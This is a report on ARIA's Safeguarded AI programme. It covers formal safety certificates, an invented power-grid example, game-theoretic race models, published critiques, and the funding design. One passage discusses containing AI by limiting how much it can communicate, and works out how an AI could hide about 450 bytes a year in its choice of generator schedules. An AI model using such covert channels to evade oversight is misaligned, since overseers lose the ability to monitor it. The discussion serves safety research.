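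- v is one person, and V is everybody in the model.
- World is the world model, and S is the place in it where a controller goes. "S ↦ AIController" puts the AI system there, and "S ↦ DoNothing" replaces it with something that takes no action.
- ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The formula compares two histories with the same chance events, one with the AI system in control and one without. If a storm injures somebody in both, the injury does not count against the AI system. The probability that at least one person comes to harm only in the history with the AI system must be below one in 10,000.

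The formula leaves two choices to whoever writes the specification. The first is the period it covers. A risk of one in 10,000 per day adds up to about 3.6% a year, which would be far too high for many uses.

The other choice is what to compare the AI system with. A power grid with no controller would soon black out, and many people would come to harm. If that is the comparison, an AI system could harm those same people in some other way without breaking the limit. A grid engineer would want to compare it with the existing control system.

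Dalrymple and colleagues defined harm in a way that deals with this better. In their definition, an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than a default suited to the context and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Somebody still has to choose the default, and they described the definition as only a starting point. Dalrymple likewise offered his formula as an example of what the programme's language should be able to express. The revised thesis replaced the example word "Harmed" with "Injured", which is narrower and easier to define.

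### An example: controlling a power grid

Balancing an electricity grid was the first item on Dalrymple's list of possible demonstrations. The example below is invented and far simpler than any real grid.

A town needs between 60 and 100 megawatts (MW) of power, and its wind farm supplies between 0 and 30 MW. The town also has three gas generators of 50 MW each. Each day, every running generator has a 0.005 probability of breaking down, independently of the others. Demand and wind stay constant all day. An AI controller decides each morning how many generators to run, and there is no time to start another if one fails. A blackout is unsafe, and its highest acceptable probability is 10⁻⁴ per day.

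Each condition C is a pair of numbers, the demand and the wind. The family I contains every pair within the two ranges, so it is infinite. The model assigns probabilities only to the breakdowns, so it does not treat any pair as likelier than another.

If all three generators are running and one fails, the other two supply 100 MW, which is always enough. A blackout therefore needs at least two failures on the same day, which has probability 3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³, or about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. This is within the limit, and the argument works for every pair in I.

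Now suppose the AI controller has learned to save fuel by switching off one generator whenever the wind reaches 30 MW. If demand is then 100 MW, losing either of the other two generators leaves 80 MW of supply and causes a blackout. The probability of this is about 1%, a hundred times the limit, so no valid certificate can exist for this controller. A good verifier would report the demand and wind pair (100, 30) as a counterexample, and developers could add it to the training.

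The controller might then learn to switch off a generator only when demand minus wind is 50 MW or less. One generator is enough on such a day, so a blackout requires both running generators to fail, which has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The new controller still saves fuel on quiet, windy nights, and a proof exists for it.

A tester would have to approach the same question by counting blackouts. If the daily probability of a blackout is q, the probability of n days without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, so after n days without a blackout, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that q is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes it as very accurate when n is large.

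The tester therefore needs about 30,000 independent days without a blackout, or 82 years on a real grid, to support a limit of 10⁻⁴. Many controllers that meet the limit would fail this test. For example, one with a true risk of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ would pass only about one time in nine.

A simulator could run 30,000 days quickly, but the tester would then be relying on a model too. The tests would also cover only the conditions the tester happened to sample. If strong wind and peak demand coincide on one day in 1,000, the test of the first fuel-saving controller would include about 30 such days, and there is about a three-in-four chance that none would end in a blackout.

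Its average risk over all days would be at most 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, so it would meet a limit on the average but fail Dalrymple's limit, which applies to each condition separately. The average may be a reasonable standard if windy peak days are that rare, but not if the weather changes or an attacker can cause the dangerous condition.

The proof has a different weakness, which is that its model treats the generators' breakdowns as independent. Suppose that on one day in 2,000, extreme cold cuts off the gas supply and stops all three generators together. The true risk of a blackout is then at least 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the limit, but the certificate still passes because the proof is correct and only the model is wrong. Testing on the real grid would eventually expose the mistake, since 30,000 days would include about 15 of these failures. Checking the historical records would also expose it.

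Dalrymple and colleagues gave a formula for how much errors like this matter. If the probability that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a more detailed model of the grid works in half-hour steps, so that n is 48 for a day. With an ε of one in 10,000, the probability that the model goes wrong at some point could be as high as 0.48%, which is 48 times the limit on blackouts. To keep this probability below the limit, the modellers would need an ε of about two in a million.

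They replied to the general worry by saying that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. This would help a great deal in the grid example, because an experienced engineer who read "breakdowns are independent" would probably object at once. It would help less in a field where nobody knows which assumption is wrong.

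### The three areas

Dalrymple divided the programme so that each area would answer a different sceptic.

| Area | Claim that Dalrymple wanted to refute | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can write a formal definition of safety in the real world | Software that lets experts who are not mathematicians write and improve models and specifications of grids, epidemics and similar systems |
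| Machine learning | Even with a definition, AI that provably meets it could not compete economically | A controller, tested in simulation, with proven safety limits and better performance and resilience than uncertified ones |
| Applications | Even if such AI existed, nobody would use it | An organisation that keeps a system of this kind in everyday use |

The tooling area began with a language for world models. Dalrymple wanted a general framework in which people could keep adding new kinds of model and connecting them, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model, for instance, would change the demand in a model of the power grid. He did not want his teams to draw up a fixed list of the kinds of things that exist, because he agreed with the computer scientist Richard Sutton that the world is too complicated for researchers to build its details into AI by hand.

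Modellers in different fields use different mathematics, including differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets, and Dalrymple hoped to find a common language for all of them. Many of his opening questions for researchers came from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and fit together. Other teams would turn the theory into software and design an interface for people who would never read the theory.

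In the machine-learning area, researchers would adapt frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that could pass. The tooling would be public and open-source, but Dalrymple wanted this work done in secret, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for someone with a harmful one. He planned to fund a single large effort in one institution, and listed as an open question whether Britain could attract strong enough people to do it.

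For the applications area, Dalrymple wanted problems that scientists already understood and that were difficult mainly because they involved many components. He also wanted outcomes that were not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, and an existing method to compete with. By the end of the programme, he hoped for a convincing demonstration in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

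These are sensible criteria for a first attempt, but they select the problems for which a good world model is easiest to build. Success with power grids would therefore be only weak evidence that the approach would work for an AI system that gives people advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has a much wider range of examples, including household robots, stabilising the climate, and translating computer code and replacing insecure software, which is close to the direction Ammann chose in 2026.

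Dalrymple wrote that success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile, but that a route to safe and very powerful AI needed all three. In the grid example, the tooling teams would provide the language for describing the generators and the program that checks the certificate, but on their own they would have no controller to check. The machine-learning researchers could train the controller and find the proof, but only if they had a specification and a checker. The applications team would know what a grid operator needs and could persuade one to use the system, but without the other two areas it would have no system to offer.

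A single director is well placed to plan three areas of work that depend on each other, since reviewers who scored them as separate proposals might easily fund only two. But this dependence also makes the plan fragile. If each area independently had an even chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be only one in eight.

### How a demonstration was supposed to change the race

Dalrymple hoped that a proof about a power grid would change what governments and companies believed was possible, and therefore what it was in their interest to do. He did not expect the proof itself to protect the world from dangerous AI.

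He wanted scientists to agree that developers could confine their use of frontier AI to systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against other people's uncontrolled AI. This had to be possible in less than 15 years. In the meantime, the guaranteed systems had to provide more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He argued that if the competitors believed all this, they could agree to take the safer route and would have no reason to break the agreement.

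To support the argument, Dalrymple used a model with two players who each choose between safe design and mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1. He assumed that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in an accident and safe design a 0.6% chance. If only one player chooses safe design, that player wins the race 5% of the time. A player who loses to a successful mainstream rival keeps 10% of the winner's value.

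Safe design also costs money, because the players give up most of the profits from AI for T years. The share of the total value that they keep is:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here α₀ is the share they keep during those years, and γ is the value today of a pound next year. Dalrymple set γ at 1/1.0533, based on American interest rates. He assumed that after a successful programme T would be 10 years and α₀ would be 16.9%, which makes α about 0.66. α is so high because, at that interest rate, about 59% of the value of all future profits comes after the first ten years.

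The expected results for one player are:

| This player's choice | The other chooses safe design | The other chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51, for example, is the result for a player who breaks the agreement. That player wins the race 95% of the time but has an accident in half of those cases, which gives 0.475. The 5% of cases in which the safe player wins add about 0.03.

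Each player does best by matching the other's choice of safe design or mainstream AI. If the other player chooses safe design, for example, doing the same yields 0.66 rather than 0.51. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt that the others will help. Cooperation and the race are both stable, since neither player gains by switching alone.

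Dalrymple thought that people in 2024 saw a much less promising game, in which safe design would take about 30 years and provide only 3% of the value in the meantime. Under those expectations, both players would prefer to race. With a somewhat shorter delay, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperating but each would gain more by cheating. He hoped a successful programme would shift expectations to 13 years and 6%, just inside the stag hunt. His two thresholds are also close to the border. In his model, cooperation is just stable at 14 years and 5%, but not quite at 15 years and 5%.

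Even in the stag hunt, the players need a good deal of trust. With the table's numbers, safe design is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is at least 57% likely to choose it too.

The result also depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident assumption available, not as a forecast. If the other numbers stay the same, cooperation is stable only when the players put the chance of an accident with mainstream AI above about 34%. A company that puts it at 10% would do better to race, whatever its rival does. Dalrymple recognised this and included a graph in which the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the risk rises. A demonstration on a power grid could persuade people that safe design is quick and profitable, but it would not show how dangerous mainstream AI is.

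Kolly and Segerie published a timetable for the plan in 2023. In it, the leading AI companies would jointly agree to invest more in the approach in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028. An international consortium would follow by 2029. Safeguarded AI is due to finish at the end of 2027, which would leave the companies about a year to act on its final results before the 2028 deadline.

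## Testing the thesis before the money is committed

People outside ARIA can challenge a director's idea at workshops before the thesis exists, in comments once the director publishes it, and on the panel of experts that advises ARIA's leaders before they approve a programme. According to ARIA's *Our approach to funding* (2024), the first directors started holding workshops as soon as they arrived in October 2023, then asked for comments from industry, trade bodies, learned societies, universities, research councils and other public bodies. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2024) records hundreds of meetings and laboratory visits across all the directors by the following spring.

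Dalrymple held his programme's first workshop in December 2023, about two months into the job. He brought five groups of questions, nearly all about the mathematics of a common modelling language, and the participants added more. They pointed out that the structure he hoped to use for combining ordinary probabilities with worst-case uncertainty had a weakness, because swapping the order of two independent steps in a model could change the answer. They also asked whether safety proofs for the parts of a system could be joined into a proof for the whole, which matters for any system bigger than a demonstration.

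These questions were useful, but they were about how to build the language. People who make time to discuss category theory for safe AI have mostly accepted that the project is worth trying, and they are not well placed to judge whether a grid operator would want the result.

To give ARIA a reason to refuse a thesis, a reviewer has to argue that it can't succeed or that success wouldn't matter much. Arguing that it will probably fail isn't enough, because ARIA expects most of its programmes to fail.

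### What the feedback changed

One of the two changes Dalrymple listed in version 1.1 of the thesis was to move the first call for applications teams from last place to second, right after the call for theorists. He did this because commenters had worried about whether anyone could apply the method. These teams would get a small amount of money to find out what customers needed, collect data, and draft models and specifications by hand before the programme's software existed. ARIA said in its 2024 notice for the call that the teams' specifications would serve as benchmarks for the whole programme.

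This was probably the most valuable result of the consultation. A team that tries to define "unsafe" for a real supply chain may find that it can't, and under the new sequence it would find out before ARIA had paid for most of the software.

The other change left the structure of the machine-learning area open. Dalrymple settled it in a further revision in August 2024, replacing the area's four parts with four objectives for a single organisation and accepting weaker kinds of proof. He also moved the work on how groups choose acceptable risks into the tooling area, so that several academic teams could do it in public. In a new section, he proposed joint workshops, research visits and information-sharing with other countries.

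The central bet on world models and machine-checked proofs stayed the same. Dalrymple recorded the suggestions he accepted but not the ones he rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone told him this bet was wrong. The programme had already launched when he published the revisions, so public comment could still affect how ARIA spent the money but not whether the programme started.

The fullest public criticism came later still. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticised both *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answered both critics.

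Dickson criticised two different proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of AI that provably never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons, while Dalrymple wanted an agreed limit on the probability of harm for one system doing one job. Much of Dickson's scorn for perfect guarantees therefore does not apply to Safeguarded AI, but his practical objections do.

### Modelling the physical and social world

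Dickson mainly argues that a proof is about symbols, while engineers have to deploy things in the world. The engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a formal tool to look for errors in the lander's computer system, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. He also points out that no self-driving car comes with a formal guarantee that it will not crash, even though companies have spent a great deal on these cars and lives are at stake.

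Ammann replied that a model has to be true but does not have to be exact. A model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be correct even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. The technical name for such a model is a "sound overapproximation". It allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't. If an AI system is safe in every case the model allows, it is also safe in every real case.

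In a comment on her essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that people could produce sound models that were also "non-vacuous", meaning tight enough to be useful. Whether they can is the central question, and the invented town with three gas generators shows why. The town's certificate depended on the generators breaking down independently, each with a probability of 0.005 a day.

Suppose a cautious modeller drops that assumption and allows the breakdowns to be linked in any way. The expected number of failures per day is 3 × 0.005 = 0.015, and every blackout requires at least two failures, so the probability of a blackout could be as high as 0.75%. That is 75 times the limit of one in 10,000. No controller can now qualify for a certificate, even one that runs all three generators every day. Adding a fourth generator lowers the bound only to 0.67%.

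The new model is sound but too cautious to produce a certificate. To get one, somebody has to find out how the generators fail together, perhaps from maintenance records, or perhaps change the system by giving them separate gas supplies. Ammann is right that a model needn't be exact, but a cautious model still has to be based on knowledge of how the system behaves.

Engineers have or can collect much of this knowledge for a power grid. Dalrymple had asked for applications that scientists already understood, so the objection is weaker against his planned demonstrations than against the wider uses supporters had in mind.

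One of those uses was screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann answered that it wouldn't require simulating a human body, because a checker could compare each of a virus's proteins with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and clear the virus if none of its proteins could help it get in. She accepted that this would also block some useful gene therapies. But her check would miss another route to harm that Dickson had already mentioned, in which somebody uses a gene-editing tool to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

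Omohundro suggested avoiding the prediction by having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and engineers prove that the machine can make only those. This is much easier to prove, but the board would then have the hard task of deciding which sequences to permit.

Some of the uses on Dalrymple's list were open to the same objection, including epidemics, robots working around people, and research planning. Ammann wrote in 2025 that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out over a large group. A reviewer who made that point in early 2024 could have shortened the list.

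Ammann's second line of defence was to monitor the system in use. She gave the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how large an error this simplification can cause, but a monitor could detect when the ball behaved unexpectedly and switch to a simpler controller. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. This is a little unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks the model. He has a better case against the word "guarantee", which suggests that no such condition applies.

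### Specifications that leave something out

Even a perfect model is useful only if somebody can say what counts as harm. Dickson gives misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so no property of the photograph makes it safe.

A commenter on Dickson's essay gave a more awkward example because it comes from software, where formal methods work best. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors against each other. But proving that a program will never harm outside systems is much harder than proving that it is safe from them. To prove that it will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, the programmer would need a specification that describes every other system on the internet that the program might touch, including the faults that nobody has found.

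Like Dalrymple in 2022, Ammann thought that a specification only had to list the states a system must never enter. People can read and criticise such a list, whereas it is hard to tell how written principles used in training will affect an AI model's behaviour. She gave up on formally specifying safety for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

With that concession, the objection does little to undermine the programme's planned demonstrations. A blackout or a late delivery of medicine is easy to define, which leaves the political question of how much risk people will accept.

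It counts more heavily against Ammann's larger claim that the approach could contain AI systems able to exploit human psychology. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a specification against that. The closest answer in her essay is a limit on what the AI system can communicate. If the system has to supply a solution and a proof that no other solution exists, it can only give that solution or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit of information.

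Most real tasks have many acceptable answers. If 1,024 different generator schedules would be acceptable for tomorrow, the AI system's choice among them can carry ten bits of information. Over a year of daily schedules, that comes to about 450 bytes, enough for a short hidden message. Ammann suggested capping the number of bits when requiring a single answer is too strict. A cap would make sense for generator schedules, but it would not help a person who asks an AI system for advice, since useful advice takes far more than a few bits.

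### Proofs about neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that the weights of a large AI model, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, are "completely intractable to reason about". In one common type of neural network, each unit is either on or off for a given input. A network with only 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools can rule out many patterns at once, but frontier models have far more than 300 units.

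Ammann largely agreed with him, and so did Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Both said the approach does not need proofs about large models, because the checker examines only the plan a model produces and the proof that comes with it.

This works for an AI system that proposes tomorrow's generator schedule, but the objection did apply to part of the 2024 thesis. Dalrymple wanted developers to turn a powerful frontier model into a network that was easy to verify, partly by shrinking it, and then put that network in charge. In August 2024 he gave more weight to checking each action during operation, and noted that checking every case in advance might need an exponential amount of computing. By 2026 Ammann accepted that it might not be feasible to find an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She hoped instead to train AI to produce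 certificates that take little computing to check.

Some writers have made a more sweeping argument, that nobody can ever show a superintelligent AI to be safe. They rely on a theorem of computer science that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will do something harmful. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Engineers can write programs that they know how to verify, so they don't need a method that works for every program. The theorem is no obstacle to Safeguarded AI, which asked for proofs about narrow systems designed to be verified.

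A newer paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, not just practical ones. Its argument includes a proof that even simplified forms of what Young calls "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

A result of this kind is less discouraging for Dalrymple's plan than it sounds, because when the answer to an NP-complete problem is yes, a computer can quickly check a short piece of evidence for it. Proof certificates rely on this difference between finding evidence and checking it. But the search may run for years without finding anything. The checker would then reject a safe system, and the developer would be tempted to deploy it anyway.

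### Time and cost

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with the models and specifications, where he thought most of the difficulty lay. Experts have already put millions of hours into modelling physics and biology, so he doubted that adding AI systems of ordinary expert ability would transform the work. He thought superintelligent AI might, but by then the safety method would be too late.

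Omohundro answered that several specialists expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. The optimists were right about proofs. Ammann reported in early 2025 that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected.

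Dickson's view of where the difficulty lay has held up better than his forecast. Ammann wrote in 2026 that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. She planned to use AI to help people write and question them, so this part of the disagreement is still unresolved.

The complaint about cost came mainly from Hatfield-Dodds, who liked the idea of using AI to write verified software but said that it would be too uncompetitive to replace general-purpose AI. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked what share of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Ammann answered that each application might be narrow, but the same workflow could produce a great many of them. The question was particularly relevant to Dalrymple, whose plan for changing the AI race needed guaranteed systems to supply more than 5% of the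 value of unconstrained AI. He named industries in which success would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but he never added up these amounts to see whether they came near 5%.

Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet. This is a weak reason for ARIA not to fund the work, because ARIA was paying for attempts at the kind of demonstration he wanted. But he was a well-informed sceptic. He had attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and they had offered him co-authorship, but he did not believe the paper's core claims. ARIA could have asked somebody like him to write the case against the thesis before approving the programme.

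### Assumptions with a date and a test

Most of these objections concern whether the method could work, but the thesis also depended on several developments outside the mathematics. Dalrymple set goals for the end of the programme but no earlier dates for checking the assumptions behind them. The table gives examples of tests he could have written down in early 2024.

| Assumption | Possible test and date | Would technical reviewers have caught a mistake? |
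|---|---|---|
| **AI progress:** general-purpose models will not soon write formal models and find proofs well enough without special training | Every six months from mid-2024, give the newest models the same set of tasks; reconsider the machine-learning award if they reach its targets first | Possibly, but only by looking again |
| **Restricted access:** one secure laboratory can stop dangerous methods from spreading | At the end of 2024, check whether anyone can download a model that does what the laboratory would keep secret | In part |
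| **International agreement:** developers and governments will confine powerful AI to systems with guarantees | By the end of 2025, one leading developer and one government besides Britain's promise in writing to use a gatekeeper for some type of AI | Unlikely |
| **Formal modelling:** experts can write models that are both sound and useful | Within a year of the first applications awards, models of two real systems fit a year of records that the modellers have not seen, and a useful controller passes | Likely |
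| **Adoption by industry:** some organisation will pay for certified AI and rely on it | By the end of 2025, one operator agrees to a trial and its regulator says what evidence it would accept | Only with people from industry on the panel |

Technical experts were best placed to judge the assumption about formal modelling, and most of the published criticism is about it. The suggested test would show that the model is unsound if the records include events it rules out, and too loose if no useful controller can pass. The test would still miss rare events, because a year without an event the model rules out supports only the claim that such events happen on fewer than about one day in 120.

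Outside the mathematics, the consultation clearly improved only the assumption about adoption, by bringing in the applications teams earlier. A grid operator or a medicines regulator would know more about adoption than a mathematician.

Machine-learning specialists could see the trend in AI progress in 2024 but disagreed about its speed, so a single review at the start was a poor way to settle the question. Repeating a test would have been cheap. The miniF2F scores that Ammann cited were available months before ARIA stopped the machine-learning award in November 2025. They measured skill at mathematics problems, not at modelling power grids, but they were a good reason to check progress again.

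The plan for secrecy had a similar weakness. Security experts could judge whether a laboratory was able to protect its files, but not whether somebody else would publish an equally powerful model. In early 2025 Omohundro pointed to DeepSeek's R1 and Microsoft's rStar-Math as signs that even models small enough for a phone might soon be able to do harm. He took this as a reason to hurry with formal methods. The same possibility also casts doubt on Dalrymple's model of the AI race, in which only two players have to agree.

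International agreement was the topic furthest from a technical reviewer's expertise. The feedback in 2024 led to plans for researchers to visit each other and share information, but these would not make a government or a company accept a limit on its AI. Even the technical part of an agreement was unfinished. Dickson had asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them was the one described in the proof. Ammann suggested cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, but still listed this as a research problem in her 2026 thesis.

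Ammann said that since 2024, AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. A panel of mathematicians and engineers would have had little special insight into the prospects for agreement, and could have detected the faster progress in AI only by meeting again.

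## Turning the thesis into funding calls and choosing teams

ARIA opened six funding calls for Safeguarded AI between April 2024 and June 2025, each to find people to carry out a part of Dalrymple's thesis. Applicants could often choose their own methods, but they had to accept that the part was worth doing and would fit with the rest.

| Call | Opened | Budget | Awards planned | What applicants had to accept |
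|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 11 April 2024 | £3.5m, then £1.9m for a second phase | 10–16 (ARIA made 22) | One formal language can describe many kinds of system, including their probabilities and causes |
| First applications | 7 August 2024 | £5.4m, then £8.2m or £8.4m | About 10, then 2–4 | A gatekeeper would be valuable in an industry where the difficulty is complexity, not missing science |
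| Sociotechnical work | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m, then £1m | 2–6 in the first phase | People will build and use safeguarded AI, so the task is to govern it well |
| Platform and interfaces | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 | The software should implement the theory teams' language, and AI safety needs formal, quantitative guarantees |
| Machine learning: planning grants | 2 April 2025 | £1m | Up to 5 | The thesis's four machine-learning objectives, and the need for strict security |
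| Machine learning: main award | 25 June 2025 | £18m | 1 | The same, and that one non-profit organisation should do all of it |

ARIA gave both figures for the second applications phase in the same document. With either figure, the calls and their planned second phases total about £57 million, nearly all of the programme's £59 million. The main machine-learning award was almost a third of the £59 million.

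ARIA began with theory because, as it told applicants, most of the thesis depended on whether this work made progress. This was sensible, since the first theory budget was only about 6% of the programme's money. But ARIA invited software teams to apply without waiting to see whether the theory progressed. The theorists were due to deliver a full description of their language in September 2026, 19 months after that invitation, according to the timetable ARIA later gave machine-learning applicants. ARIA planned for the software teams to start in June 2025 and would decide a year later whether to keep funding them, about three months before the description was due.

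But waiting until September 2026 to start the software teams would have left them about 15 months before the programme ended, and the applications teams would have had no time to use the software. A director who wants to go from new mathematics to a working product in four years has to fund some of the later steps before knowing whether the earlier ones have worked.

### Many small teams for the theory

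ARIA asked each theory team to choose one problem the language might need solved and compare two or three approaches, rather than submit a complete plan for the language. Teams also had to define success precisely enough that someone could, in principle, write the criteria in a proof assistant such as Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA planned to choose one team as lead author. In the second phase, that team would combine the results into a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. ARIA hoped the language might matter as much as the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which led to the database language SQL. Codd wrote his paper alone, but the lead author would have to reconcile the work of people used to different kinds of mathematics. ARIA knew about this problem and thought that bringing such people together was part of the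 solution.

ARIA made collaboration one of the measures of success. Theory teams would meet every quarter to look for ways to connect their work. Twice a year, they would report in a confidential survey whether they used each other's results and how well they worked together. ARIA would also consider whether people outside the programme were excited by the work. It described these measures as a rough estimate of each team's Shapley value, a game theory term for the amount a team adds to the total, averaged over every order in which the teams could have joined.

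An invented example shows where such a survey could go wrong. Team A has a 60% chance of solving a problem. Team B uses an unrelated method and has an independent 30% chance. A solution is worth 10 points, and a second solution adds nothing. Alone, A is worth 6 points and B is worth 3. Together they are worth 7.2, because there is a 28% chance that both fail. B adds 3 points if it joins first and 1.2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.1.

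B is useful as insurance even though A never uses its work. But B would do badly in a survey of whose results people use, unless outsiders happened to like its work. ARIA's measure rewards teams for joining the common approach, which is right if that approach is sound, but if it is wrong, a team like B may be the most valuable in the programme.

Teams could change direction if their original problem turned out to be badly chosen or too hard, but they had to discuss the change with the director first. Alex Kavvos's project at Bristol may be an example. ARIA first announced it as work on "Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics", a way of describing systems that move between states, but by November 2025 listed it as "Event Structures as World Models".

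### One organisation for machine learning

For the machine-learning area, by contrast, ARIA was asking even before the first call for people who might form a team inside a single organisation, either a new one or an offshoot of an existing one. In the first of the competition's two phases, it offered planning grants to teams of one or two full-time people, who would spend three and a half months writing a proposal for the main award. ARIA funded what it later called "a handful of teams", but anyone could compete for the main award of £18 million.

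ARIA expected final proposals of 30 to 50 pages. Applicants could use up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine questions about the organisation. They had to explain which legal form would stop the pursuit of profit from distorting the organisation's mission, how the organisation would choose and replace its board, and how it would decide whether to release a model. They also had to prevent a spin-off or successor from taking the inventions away from that mission. The technical work would take place in a secure environment, with serious measures against leaks of model weights or algorithms.

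This balance is unusual for a research grant, but it makes sense if you share Dalrymple's view that the work had to stay secret. If he was wrong, or if others were about to publish similar methods, applicants were spending most of their proposal on a problem the programme could not solve.

The conditions also reduced the number of possible applicants. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities as hosts because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Either could create a British non-profit with its own board and legal structure, but few existing organisations could have met the conditions without setting up a new one. The winner would then have needed to hire leading researchers for a two-year project.

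Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on winning ARIA's award, so a philanthropist or company, and not only the programme director, would have had to think the plan was worth paying for. This is a useful check on one person's enthusiasm, though a funder who already believed in guaranteed safe AI would not have been very independent.

ARIA also asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf AI tools already did each of the four jobs in the research plan, and to forecast how much general progress in AI would improve the results over the next two years. These questions came more than a year after the first thesis, but they tested the assumption that specialised machine-learning work was necessary. An applicant answering honestly might have concluded that waiting for the next general-purpose model would achieve much of what ARIA was offering to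 fund.

With many small theory teams, one could fail without stopping the others, and the director could put more money into the most promising work. The main danger was that the teams' results would never fit together. A single machine-learning organisation could coordinate its own work, which mattered because ARIA warned applicants not to pursue the four objectives separately or one after another. It would also need only one secure laboratory. But the rest of the programme would depend heavily on that organisation. Under ARIA's timetable, the organisation was to approve the platform's requirements in May 2026 and take over maintaining the code in 2027, while also developing the AI that applications teams would use.

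The planning grants were a good way to reduce this risk. For about 6% of the cost of the main award, ARIA could compare several detailed plans before it chose one, and it kept the right to choose none. It could also share good ideas about governance among applicants. But the planning phase could only help ARIA find the best organisation for the task the director had set. ARIA cancelled the main award in 2025, before any organisation could show whether the arrangement worked.

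### Yoshua Bengio as scientific director

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, joined the programme in August 2024. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), he would give scientific and strategic advice across the programme, especially on applications and machine learning. Each team with a planning grant could have at least two meetings of about 90 minutes with him and Dalrymple.

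Despite his title, Bengio was an adviser and did not share the programme director's powers. Dalrymple still had to recommend which projects to fund. Dalrymple's plan came largely from mathematics and software engineering, so Bengio's expertise in machine learning was useful to him. Bengio's fame probably also helped attract applicants.

Bengio may also have influenced the technical plan. In the month of his appointment, Dalrymple revised the thesis to accept weaker kinds of proof. The machine-learning call gave "amortised inference" as one option, which means training a neural network to give quick, approximate answers to probability questions that would otherwise need a long calculation. This method is close to Bengio's own research.

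Bengio was a less useful check on the central idea. He had co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and ARIA cited the similarity between his research and Dalrymple's as a reason for appointing him. He was well placed to tell Dalrymple that a particular method was weak, but unlikely to argue that ARIA should fund something else.

### How a proposal became an award

ARIA set out the procedure for the machine-learning planning grants as follows:

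1. Staff check each applicant's identity, look for national security risks and conflicts of interest, and reject proposals that break the format rules.
2. A technical member of staff checks that each proposal is within the scope of the call, and the director reviews the result. The director and a technical colleague also judge its quality separately. They can reject it as too weak only if they agree.
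3. The director and at least three other experts assess the remaining proposals against the published criteria. At least two of the experts must come from outside ARIA, and at least one reviewer must be based in the UK.
4. The director and all the reviewers meet to discuss every proposal. If something is unclear, the director can arrange a conversation with the applicant or send written questions.
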